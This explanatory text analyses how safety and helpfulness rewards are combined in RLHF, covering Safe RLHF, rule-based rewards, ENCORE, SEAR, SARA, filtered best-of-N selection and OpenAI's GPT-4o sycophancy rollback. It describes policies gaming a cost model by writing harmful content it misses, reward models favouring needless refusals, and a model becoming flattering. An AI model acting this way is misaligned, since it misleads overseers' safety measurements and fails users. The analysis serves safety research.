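*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains two models on separate preferences. A reward model learns which answer is more helpful, and a cost model learns which is more harmful. The policy should be as helpful as possible while its average cost stays below a limit $d$. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the problem and its Lagrangian as

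$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \ \text{ subject to }\ \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)\big]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how many points of helpfulness one point of harm cancels out. Training alternates between updating the policy with PPO and updating $\lambda$. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit, so harmful answers lose more reward. It falls when the cost drops below the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight.

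The implementation splits the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost, then divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so the weight of the KL penalty stays the same as $\lambda$ changes. Apart from the KL penalty and the limit, which is the same for every answer, each answer's score is $(r-\lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$.

Suppose a user again asks for a phishing email inside a novel. The cost model detects the email in the second chapter below but not in the third.

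| Chapter | $r$ | $c$ | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the scam without a usable email | 0.5 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Contains a working email | 3 | 2 | 3.00 | 1.33 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| Contains a working email that the cost model misses | 3 | −1 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.67 |

Once $\lambda$ passes 0.83, the harmless chapter scores higher than the recognised email, but the third chapter scores highest at every value of $\lambda$ above zero. As the policy writes the third chapter more often, the measured cost falls, which reduces the pressure to be safe. Because a constraint enforces what the cost model measures, the cost model needs as much scrutiny as any other reward model.

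The limit also applies to the average cost. If 90% of answers have a cost of −2 and the other 10% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.8 and the policy satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods with stricter conditions. HC-RLHF replaces the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD compares whole distributions of costs. Any such limit needs a cost scale on which zero separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Comparisons between answers can't set that zero on their own, so somebody also has to mark individual answers as safe or unsafe.

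*BeaverTails* (2023) reports lower costs on red-team prompts, which try to provoke harm, after training a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model in this way. However, those costs were measured by the static cost model, and a policy that had learned to exploit the cost model would also show lower costs.

An adjustable $\lambda$ means the developer doesn't have to guess the right balance between helpfulness and harm in advance. But at any moment the policy still maximises a single number, as it would with a weighted average. The second reward signal mainly adds a second set of labels. Annotators who give a single preference label have to decide how much helpfulness a given harm is worth, and the label doesn't show what they decided. They don't have to make that decision if they judge harm separately.

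### Written rules and how much to trust them

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, OpenAI's researchers take the second signal from short written rules. One rule might be that a refusal should not be judgmental, and a language model grades how well each answer follows it. The researchers attribute some over-caution and moralising to human annotators who had no precise instructions, which fits Anthropic's experience with therapy replies. When the developer's policy changes, editing a rule is much cheaper than relabelling comparisons.

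Training with rules achieved an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The paper attributes the gain to a better balance between usefulness and safety. The rules both added a signal and gave the grader more precise instructions, and this comparison can't separate the two effects. Human annotators working from equally detailed rules might have closed some of the gap.

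With several rules, a developer has to decide how much weight to give each one. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to set these weights without extra training. (This Li is not the Li of the four-score study.) They used ten safety rules, such as not stereotyping people by race or gender, and had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate about 70,000 pairs of answers against each rule. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, initialised from the first Skywork-Reward, to predict all ten ratings.

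The weights depend on the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is high when the ratings are spread evenly and low when most of them are the same. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the answer that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.84 on HH-RLHF. Li and colleagues therefore set the weight of rule $k$ to

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

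where $H_k$ is the rule's entropy and $\tau$ is 2 by default. Suppose one rule gives 90% of answers the top rating and the rest the bottom one, for an entropy of 0.33, while another spreads its ratings evenly over ten values, for an entropy of 2.30. The first rule then gets about 2.7 times the weight of the second.

The table gives the percentage of correct judgements on RewardBench's safety items. In the Do Not Answer subset, the right answer is a refusal.

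| Reward model | Do Not Answer | XSTest, safe prompts | All safety items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, no Skywork initialisation | 84.5 | 13.6 | 66.6 |
| Single score, initialised from Skywork | 80.8 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Ten rules, weights from a trained network | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| ENCORE | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

The first row is an extreme example of a reward model that favours refusals. It scored the helpful answer higher for only 13.6% of the safe XSTest prompts, and a policy trained on it would probably refuse most of them. Starting from Skywork's weights raised that share to 60%, and the rules added another 10 to 14 points. Most of ENCORE's lead over equal weights came from Do Not Answer, so weighting by entropy mainly improved the model's scoring of prompts that should be refused.

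The result was less clear with another reward model as the starting point. Equal weights did worse than a single score (77.7% against 79.3%), while ENCORE reached 83.1%. On the safe XSTest prompts, the single score did best at 78.0%, compared with 68.8% for ENCORE and 42.0% for equal weights. Adding rules therefore doesn't reliably reduce the preference for refusals.

The theory behind the weights is also weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues prove that a rule gets almost no weight in training if it doesn't rate good answers above bad ones, and they treat maximum entropy as the sign of such a rule. But a useful rule that spread its ratings evenly from worst to best and ranked every pair correctly would also have maximum entropy. The correlation on real data is strong, but it comes from only ten rules, so a developer with different rules should check it again.

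Nobody trained a policy on ENCORE, so it may have errors that don't show up in its accuracy and would appear only during optimisation. All ten ratings come from one language model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, and one network learns to predict them. If Llama3-70B-Instruct misses a phishing email inside a novel when it rates the text under each rule, changing the weights on the ratings won't correct the reward.

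### Rewards for reasoning and for not refusing

Two of the TARS researchers return to over-refusal in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. Their model, SEAR, receives one reward for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and another for giving a safe final answer. A moderation service supplies both rewards, and the reasoning reward stops increasing once the harm score reaches 0.3. For harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a Skywork-Reward-V2 score and a grade from GPT-5-mini.

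At first, the team summed the two rewards on harmful prompts and applied the total to the whole response. The reasoning became steadily more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful.

| Response | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless reasoning, safe answer | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmful reasoning, slightly unsafe answer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

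GRPO would reinforce every token of the second response, including its worse answer. The team solved this by computing separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, so each reward affects only the text it scores. The second response's reasoning tokens then get a positive advantage, and its answer tokens get a negative one.

The team scored each method by the quadratic mean of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts. Rewarding only the answer gave 0.892, adding the rewards together gave 0.910, and separating them gave 0.930. A model can score fairly high on this average while doing badly on one of the two measures. For example, one that resisted every attack and refused every harmless prompt would still get 0.71. The team also averaged the weights of four training runs for each method, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance.

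All three versions used the same reward models, including Skywork on the harmless prompts. The experiment therefore supports rewarding reasoning and answers separately, but it doesn't compare several reward models with one.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, adds a reward specifically against refusing. For each harmless prompt, a 32-billion-parameter judge grades the answer from 0 (no refusal) to 10 (full refusal), and the reward is

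$$R_{\text{benign}} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal grade}}{10}$$

The table compares this method, called SARA, with RECAP, an earlier method that rewards safe final answers. Both used the same 2,000 training prompts. Higher numbers are better throughout.

| Model and test | Before | RECAP | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, helpfulness on OR-Bench | 67.6 | 67.0 | 91.2 |
| 8B, helpfulness on XSTest | 66.5 | 76.0 | 88.0 |
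| 8B, safe answers on SafeChain | 79.8 | 98.8 | 95.4 |
| 14B, helpfulness on OR-Bench | 97.8 | 99.6 | 96.8 |
| 14B, helpfulness on XSTest | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.8 |
| 14B, safe answers on SafeChain | 64.0 | 96.6 | 95.0 |

The 8B model became far more helpful on prompts that only sound harmful, though slightly less safe than with RECAP. The 14B model already rarely refused such prompts, so the new reward had little to improve. The refusal reward probably explains much of the 8B result, but SARA also rewards safe reasoning on harmful prompts. When the researchers removed parts of the reward to see which mattered, they varied only those for harmful prompts.

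A refusal grade can also miss unhelpful answers. An answer that offers to help the office manager but then gives only three useless sentences isn't a refusal, so it could earn nearly full reward. A general preference model such as Skywork-Reward should score it lower. Beacon's combined reward, which includes utility on harmless prompts, handles this case better.

### When the second signal makes mistakes

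Many systems use a safety model as a filter and let a reward model choose among the answers that pass. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (August 2026), Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto studied what happens to the harmful answers that the filter misses.

The harmful chapter from the selection argument shows how much a filter helps. The policy writes it once in 1,000 answers, and the reward model scores it above all other answers. Suppose a filter catches 90% of these chapters and never blocks a harmless answer.

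| Samples | Chance of returning the chapter, no filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

The filter lets the developer draw ten times as many samples at the same risk, but the risk still approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. Wachi and colleagues prove more generally that if the harmful answers the filter misses have a heavier upper tail of scores than the safe answers, the chance of choosing a harmful answer tends to 1, even when the filter and the reward model both have tiny average errors. If whatever makes the reward model overrate a harmful answer also always gets that answer past the filter, the filter adds nothing.

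In the main experiment, a Qwen2.5-7B model wrote 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, removed the answers it flagged as unsafe. The Beaver reward model then selected the highest-scoring remaining answer, and a separate classifier from HarmBench classified it as harmful or not. Of the answers that passed the filter, 9.1% were harmful with one sample per prompt and 13.4% with best-of-256.

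The result reversed when the team replaced Beaver with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and kept the answers, the filter and the HarmBench labels the same.

| Outcome with best-of-256 | Beaver | Skywork V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only harmful answers passed the filter | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| A harmful answer outscored every safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Harmful answers in total | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Selection with Skywork removed some of the filter's mistakes, while selection with Beaver multiplied them, probably because the two models learned to score different things. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes this Beaver reward model as a helpfulness model, built to work alongside a separate cost model for harm. It therefore scores a detailed harmful answer as helpful. Skywork's training data include safety comparisons, so it can still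 rank a refusal above a harmful answer that the filter missed.

This is a reason to keep safety in the main preference score even when a second signal is available. If the developer relies on the filter alone to judge harm, nothing catches the harmful answers it misses. The experiment doesn't show how much the filter contributed with Skywork, because it doesn't include Skywork without a filter. It also covers only selection among finished answers, whereas a policy in training could learn to write more of the harmful answers that both models miss.

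Wachi and colleagues also tested a more cautious selection method, which limits how strongly it can favor a few high-scoring answers. With Skywork, it returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time, more often than plain best-of-256. The method gives up some of the benefit of a good ranking in exchange for protection against a bad one.

### When signals outweigh each other

A new signal can do damage even if it is useful by itself. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A second OpenAI post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) discussed, gave more detail about the rewards.

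According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

When rewards are summed, two changes that each preserve the ranking of answers can reverse it together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and two changes each shift the total by 0.6 points towards flattery. With either change alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.4 points, so testing the changes separately would reveal no problem with the ranking. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training pushes the policy towards it.

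This is the company's own account of one failure, and several things changed at once, so it doesn't prove that the thumbs ratings caused the failure. The failure also involved flattery, not dangerous requests. But the same arithmetic applies when a developer adds a helpfulness reward to the training of a policy that a safety reward had kept from writing phishing emails.

The scale of the scores also matters. A safety score between 0 and 1 can separate two answers by at most 1 point, while the older 8B Skywork model can score two answers more than 20 points apart. If a developer adds the two scores, the safety score will rarely change which answer gets the higher total. GRPO doesn't correct this, because it standardises the total after the addition. TARS avoids the problem by not adding its two scores, and CSRM multiplies safety by helpfulness, so an answer needs both to score well.

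Developers have relied on several signals for years. Li and colleagues mention in their four-score study that Meta trained Llama 2-Chat with two reward models and balanced them during PPO. OpenAI's 2025 posts describe a primary reward used alongside others, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that it is always trying new signals, "but each one has its quirks". Amazon's recipe for Rufus-Air is simpler, combining one Skywork score with a length penalty. Before training with any such combination, a developer can score the same refusals, helpful answers and harmful answers with each signal and with the total, and check which answer ranks highest.
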